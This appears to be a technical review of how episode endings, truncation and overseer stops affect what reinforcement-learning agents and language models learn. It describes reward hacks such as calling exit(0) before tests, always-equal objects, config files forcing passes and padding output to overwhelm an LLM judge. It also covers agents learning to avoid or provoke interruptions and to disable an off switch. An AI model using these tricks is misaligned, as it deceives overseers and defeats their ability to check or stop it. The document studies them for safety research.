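| Always negative | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Mixed | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With the learned absorbing-state reward, the agent opened the right door about as often as if it had picked one of the four at random. Episode lengths help to explain the other results. Agents with the always-positive formula ran to the time limit in every task. In GoToDoor, the always-negative formula produced shorter episodes than the mixed one but fewer successes, because the agent sometimes chose a wrong ending that was quicker to reach.

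The comparison is not an entirely fair test of the remedy, since Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of it for a different kind of learning algorithm. That version succeeded in only 83% of episodes even on a task with a single ending, where the negative and mixed formulas both reached 100%. Some of its shortfall on the other tasks may therefore have causes other than multiple endings.

Their good results with the mixed formula also seem to conflict with Kostrikov and colleagues' warning that it makes agents quit early. Jena and colleagues' argument for the formula assumes an idealised classifier that always rewards the expert's action and penalises any other, so neither looping nor quitting can beat the expert's route. Early in training, however, an agent rarely takes the expert's actions, so it mostly receives penalties. On short grid tasks it can apparently get through that phase.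 This may be harder for a walking robot that learns to fall over at once, because it then gets little practice at walking.

In all of these experiments, the environment's fixed rules end the episodes, and no person or model decides when to stop. The classifier acts as a judge only in that its output becomes the reward. A policy can learn to quit under these conditions without influencing anyone's decision to stop.

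### What an ending rule gives away

The Hopper result also creates a problem for anyone measuring how well an algorithm learns from people. The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of such algorithms, warns that ending rules leak information about the task. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole balanced and the episode ends when the pole falls, so any constant positive reward teaches the agent to balance it. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so any constant negative reward teaches the agent to get there. An algorithm can solve either task by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative.

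According to the documentation, a learned reward for the absorbing state lets every algorithm exploit this leak equally well but does not stop it. The library therefore raises an error by default if a user trains one of the affected algorithms on episodes of varying length. Users can override this error, for instance when the ending rule is trivial and the task is hard, as when a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends if it falls over. Methods that copy the expert's action one step at a time do not trigger the error because they never learn from whole episodes.

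Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, had already removed variable-length episodes from their experiments for this reason. They were testing whether agents could learn from human comparisons of short clips, and ending an episode whenever a robot fell over would have given the agent information that didn't come from those comparisons. In the robot tasks, they replaced the ending with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of positions, which the agent had to learn from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they let the game restart as usual but hid lost lives and endings from the agent, so it experienced one continuous episode.

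Removing the ending signal did not prevent every kind of stalling. In one test, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of training. Some Pong agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. A program generated the comparisons from the game's real score, so the agents were exploiting gaps in the learned reward, not the impatience of a human judge.

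### Programs that quit before their tests run

Coding agents can exploit early endings in a different way. When a program stops, it returns a number called an exit code to the operating system, and 0 conventionally means success. Suppose a test script runs the agent's code and checks the results, and the agent passes if the script's exit code is 0. If the agent's code calls exit(0) before the first check, the script stops with exit code 0 and the agent gets a passing score, even if its code does nothing else.

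Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, cite Baker and colleagues (2025) among reports of language models that terminate programs early. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the exploit in a purpose-built training environment. They gave 103 coding problems incorrect test cases, so an honest solution would normally fail. A model could still pass by exiting before the checks or by writing code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs. The prompt hinted at both tricks.

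Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, in this environment for 24 steps. In the runs that learned to cheat, nearly 100% of solutions cheated by the end. That figure combines both tricks, so we can't tell from it how often the model exited early. The hints and broken tests also made cheating much easier to find and more advantageous than in ordinary training. They then gave the model extra training documents that presented reward hacking favourably, and nearly every run learned to cheat within 10 to 15 steps. This was faster and more reliable than without the documents, although the reward was the same. An incentive alone therefore does not determine whether or how quickly a policy learns to act on it.

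An early exit ends the test run, not the agent's own episode. It is still a premature closure for oversight purposes, because the checking stops before it has produced any evidence, but the agent gains from the pass rather than from the early ending. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes two related tricks that let the tests run to the end. One returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison succeeds. The other adds a configuration file that makes the testing tool report every test as passed. A policy that learned to exit early might switch to one of these if the designers fixed the exit code.

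Helff and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that a weak verifier can cause a policy to cheat, though their case does not involve an early ending. In their tasks, a model must find a rule that explains why some trains go east and others west, for example that eastbound trains carry a red car. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which satisfied a verifier that checked only whether each train had the right label. The researchers then trained two identical models in runs that differed only in the verifier. One verifier used the original names, and the other renamed the trains before checking, so that a list of names would fail. The model trained with the original names increasingly produced answers that passed only under those names, while the other model produced almost none.

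Fixed programs gave the verdicts in these experiments, so the agent had no judge to convince with its work or persuade to stop checking.

### Exploits that involve a judge

Some documented exploits depend on a person's or model's judgement. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that had to grasp an object while a human evaluated it on video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The human's judgements shaped the reward but did not determine when the attempt ended.

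Language models can mislead a model judge in a similar way. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes a training experiment where part of the reward came from a language model that checked the agent's actions. On search tasks, where success required only one action that changed anything, the agent learned to fill that action with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. These strings overwhelmed the judge, which passed work that should have failed. This particular exploit stopped after the researchers added a general check on style.

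A better judge reduces the problem but may not remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and used a second model to judge which criteria on a list each answer met. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 76 to 82% of decisions, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92%. Under the weaker judge, reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. Reward and panel scores rose together under the stronger judge, but the panel still rejected 15 to 21% of the criteria that judge newly credited in medicine and 19 to 28% in science. These shares did not fall during training.

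In that study the judge scored finished answers, so a policy could influence the verdict but not make it come sooner. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied the reverse arrangement, in which a supervisor can end the attempt but gives no other assessment. In one task, the supervisor pressed an emergency stop if a spacecraft descended too fast near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid these stops kept the craft in the air and never landed it. The policy had learned to make the supervisor less likely to stop the attempt, because in this setup a stop could only lower its reward.

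## Does bootstrapping past the cut-off remove the incentive?

Like a time limit, an overseer's stop ends the episode when the agent could have continued. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) worked out how a learning algorithm should treat a time limit, and most of their reasoning applies to other cut-offs. The right treatment depends on whether the limit is part of the task or only a convenience for training.

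### When the limit belongs to the task

If the agent really has only T steps, it can get no reward after step T, so the value of a state depends on the time left. A state near the goal has a high value when five steps remain and no value when none do. Pardo and colleagues therefore give the agent the remaining time as an extra input, which they call time-awareness. Training moves the agent's value estimate toward a number called the update target. If the agent collects reward r, arrives in state s′ and has k steps left, the target is r + γV(s′, k). After the last step, the target is just r.

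Their smallest example, the Last Moment problem, has two states. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, where it receives a reward of −1 at every step. With three steps and no discounting, jumping on the first step gives a total of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, jumping on the second gives 0, and jumping on the third gives 1, so the best policy is to wait until the last step to jump. An agent that cannot see the time cannot learn this policy, because A looks the same at every step. If it has to make the same choice each time, its best option is to stay in A for a total reward of 0.

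A hidden time limit can also mislead the agent about what causes endings. Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent that stays in its starting state for whole episodes sees one ending there every T steps, while an agent that always leaves the state sees none there. In the data, staying therefore appears to cause the ending, even though the timer runs identically for both agents.

In Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, time-awareness led an agent trained on 300-step episodes to hop forward efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the limit. The dive gains distance, and the fall that would follow doesn't count because the episode ends first. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". It is correct behaviour if the task lasts 300 steps, but useless if the robot is meant to keep going.

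### When the limit only serves training

Designers often cut episodes short because fresh starts expose the agent to more varied situations. The task itself then has no time limit, and the state at the cut-off still has a future. Pardo and colleagues set the update target to

- r, if the environment itself ended the episode
- r + γV(s′) in every other case, including a time limit.

They call this partial-episode bootstrapping. The common mistake is to use r alone at the time limit.

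The Two-Goal Gridworld shows how treating a time-limit ending as final affects behaviour. Reaching one corner of the grid gives a reward of 50, and reaching the opposite corner gives 20. Each move gives a reward of -1, and staying put gives 0. Episodes start in a random cell and last at most three steps. The standard agent, which cannot see the time and treats every ending as final, heads for the nearest goal even when it can't get there in time. The time-aware agent goes to the nearest goal if it has enough steps left and otherwise stays put. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping heads for the goal with the reward of 50 from anywhere on the grid.

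The difference comes from the effective discount factor. In cells that aren't next to a goal, a third of the standard agent's moves are the last of an episode, so a third of its updates leave out future rewards. With γ = 0.99, a cell's value is −1 + (2/3) × 0.99 × the value of the next cell on the route, as if the discount factor were 0.66. Bootstrapping includes the next cell's value in those updates too, so the discount factor stays at 0.99.

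| Moves from the goal | Large goal, standard | Small goal, standard | Large goal, bootstrapped | Small goal, bootstrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 19.0 | 49.0 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 11.5 | 47.5 | 17.8 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 3.4 | 44.6 | 15.5 |

When the standard agent is one move from the small goal and four from the large one, it compares 19 for the small goal with 12 for the large one and takes the small goal. In the same position, the bootstrapping agent compares 19 with 44.6 and heads for the large goal, although no training episode was long enough for that trip.

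On Hopper, an agent trained with bootstrapping on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, repeated the comparison with a different learning algorithm and also found large improvements. The gains were clearest for Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that reach the time limit more often.

Bootstrapping also keeps old experience usable. Many algorithms store past steps and learn from them again later. As the agent changes, it reaches the time limit in different places, so stored steps in which a cut-off counts as final become outdated. Pardo and colleagues found that bootstrapping at the time limit removed almost all of the severe slowdown in learning that a larger store of experience had caused on a gridworld. An overseer whose stops depend on the agent's behaviour would make stored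 steps go out of date in the same way.

### Three ways to count an overseer's stop

Designers usually choose among three ways to treat a stopped episode. Each sets the ending value E in the formula for an action's value, r + γ[hE + (1 − h)V], where h is the chance of a stop and V is the value of continuing.

Counting the future as zero sets E to 0, so the agent gains from a stop only when it expects a negative return from going on. Exact bootstrapping sets E equal to V, which reduces the expression to r + γV and removes h. The agent then gains nothing by hastening or delaying the stop, so a turn spent pressing the overseer to finish is wasted. Research on safely interruptible agents also seeks this indifference. The agent still benefits from improving the work, because that raises V.

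Discarding the episode isn't neutral, although it too appears to be. Many training methods make an action more likely when the episode's reward exceeds a baseline and less likely when it falls short. A discarded episode does neither, as if its reward had equalled the baseline. If the baseline is the average reward of completed episodes, every stop is in effect worth that average. The table assumes an average of 0.7 and no discounting.

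| Treatment of the stop | Ending value | Gain from a stop if V = 0.9 | Gain if V = 0.2 | Gain if V = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the future as zero | 0 | −0.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Bootstrap exactly | V | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discard the episode | 0.7 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |

Discarding stopped attempts therefore favours an agent that gets itself stopped whenever an attempt is going worse than average. Suppose half of its attempts would earn a reward of 1 and the other half 0. If it provokes a stop in every failing attempt, the attempts left in the training data average 1 instead of 0.5, though it solves no more tasks than before.

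*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for language-model answers cut off at a length limit. If training discards these answers both when it adjusts the policy and when it fits the value estimate, it maximises the average reward among answers that finish but does not directly encourage the model to finish. The proof treats a whole answer as one action, so the result is not guaranteed to hold token by token.

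Bootstrapping is also easy to get wrong in code. *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026), a software library for these calculations, requires the programmer to supply the continuation value after a truncation. That value can't be read from the library's records, because the next entry belongs to the following episode. A programmer who used that entry would give every stop the value of a fresh start, and an agent that had got stuck would gain from being stopped.

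### Is a judge part of the environment?

Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping after any early ending that the environment did not cause. In the formal theory, the environment is everything outside the agent, which would include a judge, but their examples imply a narrower meaning. In one, a designer trains an agent from starting points near the goal and gradually moves them further away. As soon as the agent reaches a state whose value it already knows well, the designer can end the episode and bootstrap. Pardo and colleagues count this ending as a cut-off even though the agent's actions bring it about, so an ending does not count as caused by the environment merely because it depends on what the agent did.

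A more useful test is whether the agent could still have earned reward the designer cares about if nobody had stopped it. Some judges stop an attempt to save computing time even though the work could have continued, and those stops call for bootstrapping. Other judges approve finished work and pass it on to a user. The agent then has nothing left to earn, so the stop is part of the task. In that case, the argument for time-awareness applies to the judge, and the agent needs to observe whatever the judge's decision depends on. Otherwise it will give the same value estimate to situations that look alike to it but end differently. Tennenholtz and colleagues did this by adding the observer's accumulated dissatisfaction to the state.

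A judge who halts harmful behaviour fits neither description. Work was left to do, but bootstrapping would cancel the effect of the judge's objection, as it did for the passenger who took the wheel, so the designer would have to add an explicit penalty. One judge may stop different episodes for any of these reasons, and a single rule will give some stops the wrong value, so a training system needs a record of the reason for each stop.

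### When the ending value is only an estimate

h cancels only if the algorithm bootstraps from the true continuation value, V. A real algorithm has only an estimate, V̂. The agent then gains V̂ − V from being stopped, so it benefits wherever the estimate is too high. For example, if V̂ is 0.6 and the agent would have earned 0.3 by continuing, it gains 0.3 from being stopped.

How much this matters depends on the learning method. Some algorithms use the one-step target r + γV̂(s′) at every step, whether or not the episode stops there, so a stop doesn't change the update even if V̂ is badly wrong. Others add up the rewards received over many steps. With these, a stopped episode is credited with V̂ while continued episodes earn V, and the difference can teach the policy to seek stops. PPO, the algorithm used for the Hopper results, can blend the two approaches in any proportion.

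Normally, experience corrects an estimate that is too high. An overseer who always stops the agent at the same point prevents this, because the agent never sees what would have come next. Pardo and colleagues note that their method needs reliable predictions, and they suggest starting episodes from widely varied states so that the agent sees more of what happens after each cut-off. That helps in a simulator, but it is harder to arrange in a conversation or a long coding task, where the state includes everything that has happened so far.

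Another option is to let the episode run on. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) extends each episode past its nominal limit until discounting makes the ignored remainder negligible. If no reward exceeds r_max in size and the designer tolerates an error of τ, the number of extra steps is

ln(τ(1 − γ)/r_max) / ln γ.

With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and τ = 0.01, that comes to 917 steps. To apply this to an overseer, a designer would record when the overseer called for a stop but let the agent continue. This gives real data about the continuation value, but it can't be used when the stop is meant to prevent damage. It also fails at γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, because later rewards are then not discounted.

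### Verdicts and real finishes

A verdict delivered at the stop creates a different problem. An agent with E = 0.8 and V = 0.6, as before, gains 0.2 from an immediate stop. If the algorithm counts the verdict as reward and also bootstraps, the stop is worth 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and the gain grows to 0.8. If the algorithm bootstraps and ignores the verdict, the gain disappears, but the algorithm also loses the information in the verdict. It has to train the value estimate on some verdicts, and in the episodes that supply them, the timing of the judge's decision matters again.

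Bootstrapping is also wrong when an ending completes the task. Suppose a robot loses 1 at every step until it reaches a goal, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the algorithm bootstraps at the goal as though the episode continued, a value of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100 satisfies the update rule in every state, including the goal, so the robot has no reason to go there. A coding agent trained this way would have no reason to submit finished work.

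The designer therefore has to bootstrap only when an episode ends with the work unfinished. When a judge controls the ending, premature closure defeats this rule, because an agent that passes off partial work as complete gets the judge to record a finish. The algorithm then gives the reward for the judge's verdict and counts future reward as zero. Bootstrapping removes the incentive to provoke stops that the judge recognises as interruptions, but not the incentive to have partial work recorded as complete.

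### Answers cut off at a length limit

Some methods have no continuation value to insert at the cut-off. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many developers use to train language models, samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group average. It learns only from whole answers, so when an answer reaches the maximum length before giving a result, the designer has to penalise it, discard it or find a way to let it finish.

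In these cases the limit is fixed and the model chooses when to conclude, so no overseer decides anything. They are still the best available evidence of how the treatment of a cut-off affects when a language model stops.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained at first with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, where an answer that hit the limit scored zero. The expected reward on a question is then

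(probability of finishing) × (accuracy of finished answers).

A model that finishes 60% of the time with 70% accuracy earns an average reward of 0.42. If it hurries and finishes 90% of the time with 60% accuracy, it earns 0.54. Training followed roughly this path. At the start, about 40% of answers hit the limit. Over the first 100 steps, the reward rose mainly because fewer answers hit the limit, while the accuracy of finished answers fell sharply. Accuracy began to recover only after that.

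This policy learned to finish earlier because of how training treated a cut-off, and the result was mostly benign. When the researchers tested the model with room for about 32,000 tokens, its average answer had shrunk from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with comparable accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, so much of the lost length had evidently been unnecessary. Once training raised the limit, answers grew longer again and performance improved.

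*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system built on GRPO, raises the concern that such penalties punish sound reasoning merely for being long. It tests two changes. Overlong filtering leaves cut-off answers out of the policy update. Soft overlong punishment replaces the sudden penalty with a gradual one. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens have no deduction, which then grows steadily to 1 at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Adding the filter raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%, and adding the gradual penalty later raised it from 38% to 41%. The changes were added one after another, so the size of each gain may depend on the order.

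The two changes have opposite effects on answer length. When *VL Norm* (2025) compared them on an arithmetic puzzle, filtering gave the longest answers and the gradual penalty the shortest, and neither improved results. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that filtering becomes less useful as the token limit rises. It helped at about 8,000 tokens, helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the model trained without filtering performed better and wrote more concisely. With a higher limit, a smaller share of unfinished answers are good ones that ran out of room.

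The two ways to filter affect length differently. Suppose one answer in a group of four is correct, one is wrong and two are cut off. The table shows each answer's reward minus the average, leaving out a rescaling step. A positive number makes the answer more likely.

| Treatment of cut-off answers | Correct | Wrong | Each cut-off answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as zero | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
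| Leave out of the update, keep in the average | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Leave out of both | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the two finished answers cancel, so there is no net push toward finishing. In the middle row, they add up to +0.5, so finishing becomes more likely even though the cut-off answers contribute nothing directly. The Skywork researchers tested all three treatments. When they left cut-off answers out of both the average and the update, the share of answers hitting the limit rose. The accuracy of finished answers kept rising, but overall training accuracy fell. When they kept cut-off answers in the average, overall accuracy continued to improve. They chose the simple zero score for their released models.

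Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with PPO, where a value estimate replaces the group average. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on open-ended programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they discarded cut-off answers from both the policy update and the value training, reward among finished answers improved, but the share of answers cut off approached 100%. Keeping those answers in the value training gave higher reward and fewer cut-offs. With no filtering, reward collapsed repeatedly.

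Training was still unreliable with the partial filter, and two of three runs in a later test collapsed. None collapsed once Zhou and colleagues also reduced the influence of questions with erratic rewards on the value estimate. Their proof allows for the near-total loss of finished answers, since the policy isn't penalized for discarded answers. But this loss doesn't show that the model sought the limit, because a policy under no pressure to finish can drift there.

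Filtering can fail with agents too, as the collapse of SWE-Master's training showed, though the cause there may be different.

*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a closer counterpart of partial-episode bootstrapping to language models. It generates answers in windows of about 8,000 tokens, updates the policy after each window and continues the unfinished answers in the next, up to a total of about 24,000. At the edge of a window, it assumes that one more token would leave the value unchanged. With γ = 1 and no reward yet, the last token then counts as neither better nor worse than expected, so the cut itself doesn't help or hurt the answer. The value estimate learns only from finished answers with real scores, which keeps it from reinforcing its own errors. The method reached 62% on AIME 2024 and took 60% less training time than a comparable PPO setup. Because the model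 resumes its answer after each cut, its estimates are eventually checked against a real score, which usually can't happen when an overseer ends the episode.

### Predicting the reward of an unfinished run

If a judge could estimate how an unfinished attempt would turn out, training could use that estimate as the reward when the episode stops. The reward would then reflect the attempt's predicted continuation value rather than a judgment of the work so far, and the algorithm would not need its own value estimate. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for coding agents, called Contextual Early Reward.

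For each task, a strong model first studies old attempts whose final test results are known and writes a weighted list of signs of success, such as reproducing the bug before editing the code. During training, the agent makes eight attempts at a task, and the system stops each one after at most 40 steps. A cheaper model scores the attempts against the list, and an attempt's reward is its score minus the group average. The attempts don't have to finish, and the system doesn't run tests on them.

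Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B this way on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and compared the method with training on complete attempts and their test results.

| Training | Length of attempts | Reward | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 44.5% |
| Standard | Complete | Final tests | 49.7% |
| Standard, learning from the first 40 steps only | Complete | Final tests | 49.8% |
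| Contextual Early Reward | At most 40 steps | Predicted | 51.6% |

The new method also used 52.7% fewer tokens during training, not counting the collection of old attempts and the writing of the lists. The lead of 1.9 points is small, and the published error margins of about one point cover chance variation in testing but not variation between training runs.

When two attempts had different test results, the predicted scores ranked them correctly only 60.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training still worked, partly because the scores could distinguish between attempts with the same test result. The standard method discarded 34.3% of its groups because every attempt in the group got the same result, while the new method skipped 9.9%.

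The method subtracts the group average, which removes the judge's error if it overrates every attempt in a group by the same amount. This works because the system compares all attempts at the same cut-off. Suppose an overseer chose when to stop each attempt, and the judge's scores were 0.1 too high at step 20 but accurate at step 40. An attempt stopped at step 20 would gain 0.1 from its timing alone, and a policy could learn to get stopped at that step. Yao and colleagues fixed the cut-off in advance, so their agents could not learn to do this.

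## Do agents learn to avoid the overseer's stop or to invite it?

When an overseer reacts to what an agent does, the agent can learn what triggers a stop and use that knowledge to prolong the episode or end it sooner. Tennenholtz and colleagues trained agents to prolong it. In their model, the Termination Markov Decision Process, a stop becomes more likely as an observer's hidden costs add up. The chance of a stop at any step is ρ(C − b), where C is the total cost so far, b is the observer's initial patience and ρ is the logistic function.

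### Learning the observer's costs

The agent learns about the costs from steps without a stop as well as from stops. Suppose b is 4 and the observer stops the agent after a certain opening move in 12 of 100 episodes. The best estimate of that move's cost is then 2, because ρ(2 − 4) is about 0.12. The agent could not estimate this cost from the 12 stops without also counting the 88 episodes in which the observer did nothing.

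The general method chooses the costs that make the recorded stops and non-stops most probable. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated cost of an action shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state at that point in the episode. Learning is slow when the observer almost always or almost never stops the agent, because one more unit of cost then barely changes the chance of a stop.

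The estimates enter the value of an action through the discount. If C includes the cost of the current action, the value is

Q(s, a, C) = r(s, a) + (1 − ρ(C − b)) × (expected value of the next step).

The agent therefore weights future reward by the probability that the episode continues. With b = 4, this weight is 0.88 when C is 2 and 0.50 when C is 4. Unlike a standard discount factor, which is fixed, the agent's behaviour can raise or lower this weight.

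For larger problems, Tennenholtz and colleagues built a version called TermPG. Three neural networks estimate the costs, and the algorithm uses the lowest estimate, which encourages the agent to try actions whose cost is uncertain. The policy receives the accumulated total as an extra input. The algorithm drops costs from this total after a fixed number of steps, as a passenger might forget an early mistake.

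Some of the tests used Backseat Driver, a driving game with an endless five-lane road where the agent earns reward by overtaking. In one experiment, the imaginary passenger disliked coins lying on the road. The agent could see the coins but learned of the dislike only by being stopped. In another, five people watched recorded driving and stopped it when they felt "continual discomfort". A model trained on their 512 stops then played the passenger. The other tests used four MinAtar games, which are simplified Atari games, with invented dislikes, such as a dislike of keeping the Breakout paddle at the side of the screen.

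The table gives average total reward over five training runs, excluding any penalties the methods added. The standard method is policy gradient, which makes actions more likely when they lead to higher returns.

| Method | Coins | Human stops | Space Invaders | Seaquest | Breakout | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Standard, fixed penalty per stop | 5.9 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
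| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 1.4 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| TermPG, penalty for estimated cost | 6.0 | 11.8 | 7.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

Much of the improvement came from the changing discount. Without it, TermPG's reward fell from 8.3 to 5.9 with human stops and from 8.2 to 0.5 in Breakout. Giving the standard method a memory of the episode did not help, although an agent with memory could in principle have worked out the observer's preferences. The standard method scored 3.4 on the coin task with memory, less than it scored without.

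These results measure reward, not the number of stops, so they are indirect evidence that the agents learned to avoid being stopped. The passenger in the human experiment was also a fixed model, so no person could change their mind about the driver as it improved. *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023) later extended this kind of model to recommendation systems, where a user's frustration can build up until they abandon a session.

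### The same observer with negative rewards

Tennenholtz and colleagues write that the goals of avoiding termination and maximising reward are aligned, because an agent that survives longer can collect more reward. This holds in their model because rewards are never negative and a stop gives zero reward.

Changing the sign of the rewards reverses this. Suppose b is 4 and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. A careful driver adds no cost, so the chance of a stop stays at 1.8% per step and the driver completes 16.9 steps on average. A careless driver adds a cost of 1 at every step, so the chance of a stop rises from 4.7% after the first step to 50% after the fourth, and the average episode lasts 3.8 steps.

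| Reward per step | Careful driver's return | Careless driver's return |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 16.9 | 3.8 |
| −1 | −16.9 | −3.8 |

The observer has the same preferences and reacts the same way in both rows, but with a reward of −1 per step, the agent does better by offending the observer as quickly as possible. Martin and colleagues proved the same effect for an idealised agent that can choose certain death, whereas here the agent depends on the observer's decision to stop it.

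A penalty for each stop could restore the incentive to drive carefully, but in this example it would have to be about 19, nearly as much as the agent could lose in a whole episode. TermPG's rule of using the lowest estimate for uncertain costs would also need reversing, because that estimate is optimistic only when the agent benefits from surviving. When every step loses reward, the optimistic assumption is that an untried action will greatly annoy the observer.

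In practice, rewards often include both positive and negative values, so one agent may avoid stops at some moments and seek them at others. A driving agent that is rewarded for overtaking and penalized for each minute on the road has reason to please the passenger on an open road and to annoy them in a traffic jam. Tennenholtz and colleagues did not train agents under negative rewards, so the reversal describes only the best policy in their model. An experiment would have to show how readily training finds that policy.

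### Making the agent ignore interruptions

An operator who needs an emergency stop has reason to want an agent that neither avoids nor seeks it. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, call this property safe interruptibility and worked out when a learning agent has it. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing for the trip. Its average reward for carrying falls to 0.5, and it learns to stay inside and sort, although its owner still considers carrying more important. They warn that removing the interrupted episodes from the training data is also likely to bias the robot.

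"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. When the operator presses the button, a separate interruption policy chooses the actions, for example by halting all movement. The agent is safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again, even if interruptions slow its learning.

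Whether this works depends on how the algorithm values the next state. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 and arrives somewhere its best action is worth 10, but the operator forces it to take an action worth 2. With γ = 0.9, two well-known algorithms draw different lessons:

- Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best action next, so it credits the move with 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.
- Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, so it credits the move with 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

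Sarsa learns to avoid places where the operator intervenes, but Q-learning does not. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a small change to Sarsa. When an interruption occurs, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

A task with two states and γ = 0.5 shows how far the avoidance can go. An agent can stay in state 1 for a reward of 0.9 per step, which gives a return of 1.8. Without interruptions, it could instead move to state 2 and earn 1 per step, for a return of 2. But at least half the time in state 2, an interruption forces it to take an action worth 0, which lowers the return from moving to less than 1.75. An agent that learns the value of its interrupted behaviour therefore stays in state 1, where it is never interrupted. It gives up 0.2 of return even if the operator would never have interrupted it again.

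The proof for Q-learning requires that the number of states be finite, that the agent be able to reach each state from any other, and that it keep trying every action in every state. An operator who always stepped in at the same place could prevent that exploration, so the agent has to ignore some presses of the button, though fewer as training goes on. Under one schedule that the proof allows, the agent ignores a press at step t with probability 1/ln t, which is still about 7% after a million steps. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) use similar schedules and explain that they guard against the worst case, an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. Schedules in which this probability falls faster may be good enough in practice.

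The result also doesn't automatically carry over to several agents that learn together. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, accepting a small penalty so that Adam brakes less often, even though he still can. Making each car safely interruptible on its own would not prevent this, because Bob's car learns from interruptions to Adam's. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that removing interrupted steps from the data can solve the problem in their setting if the agents can detect interruptions.

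### The off-switch test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests this question with an agent that must walk through a warehouse to a goal worth 50, losing 1 at every step. Its route includes a narrow corridor with an interruption tile. When the agent enters the tile, there is a 50% chance that the system holds it there until the episode ends at step 100, while it keeps losing 1 per step. A button elsewhere in the room disables the interruption, but reaching it makes the route longer.

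If the direct route took 10 steps and the detour 14, an agent that left the button alone would average (40 − 100)/2 = −30, while one that pressed it would get 36, so agents have a large incentive to disable the off switch. Leike and colleagues wanted the agent to take the direct route and accept the interruptions, and they scored this separately.

Researchers trained two agents for a million steps each: A2C, a policy gradient method, and Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning that uses neural networks. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not. The researchers trained each agent 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C's training was unstable.

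Rainbow's indifference depended on which action the program recorded during an interruption. The agent chose to move left, but the system replaced this with a move up, which kept it on the tile. Leike and colleagues had to change the program so that it recorded the result under "up". If the program had recorded it under "left", the agent would have learned that moving left in the corridor often fails and leads to a long run of penalties. The interruption would then have become part of the task, and the Q-learning agent would have had an incentive to avoid it.

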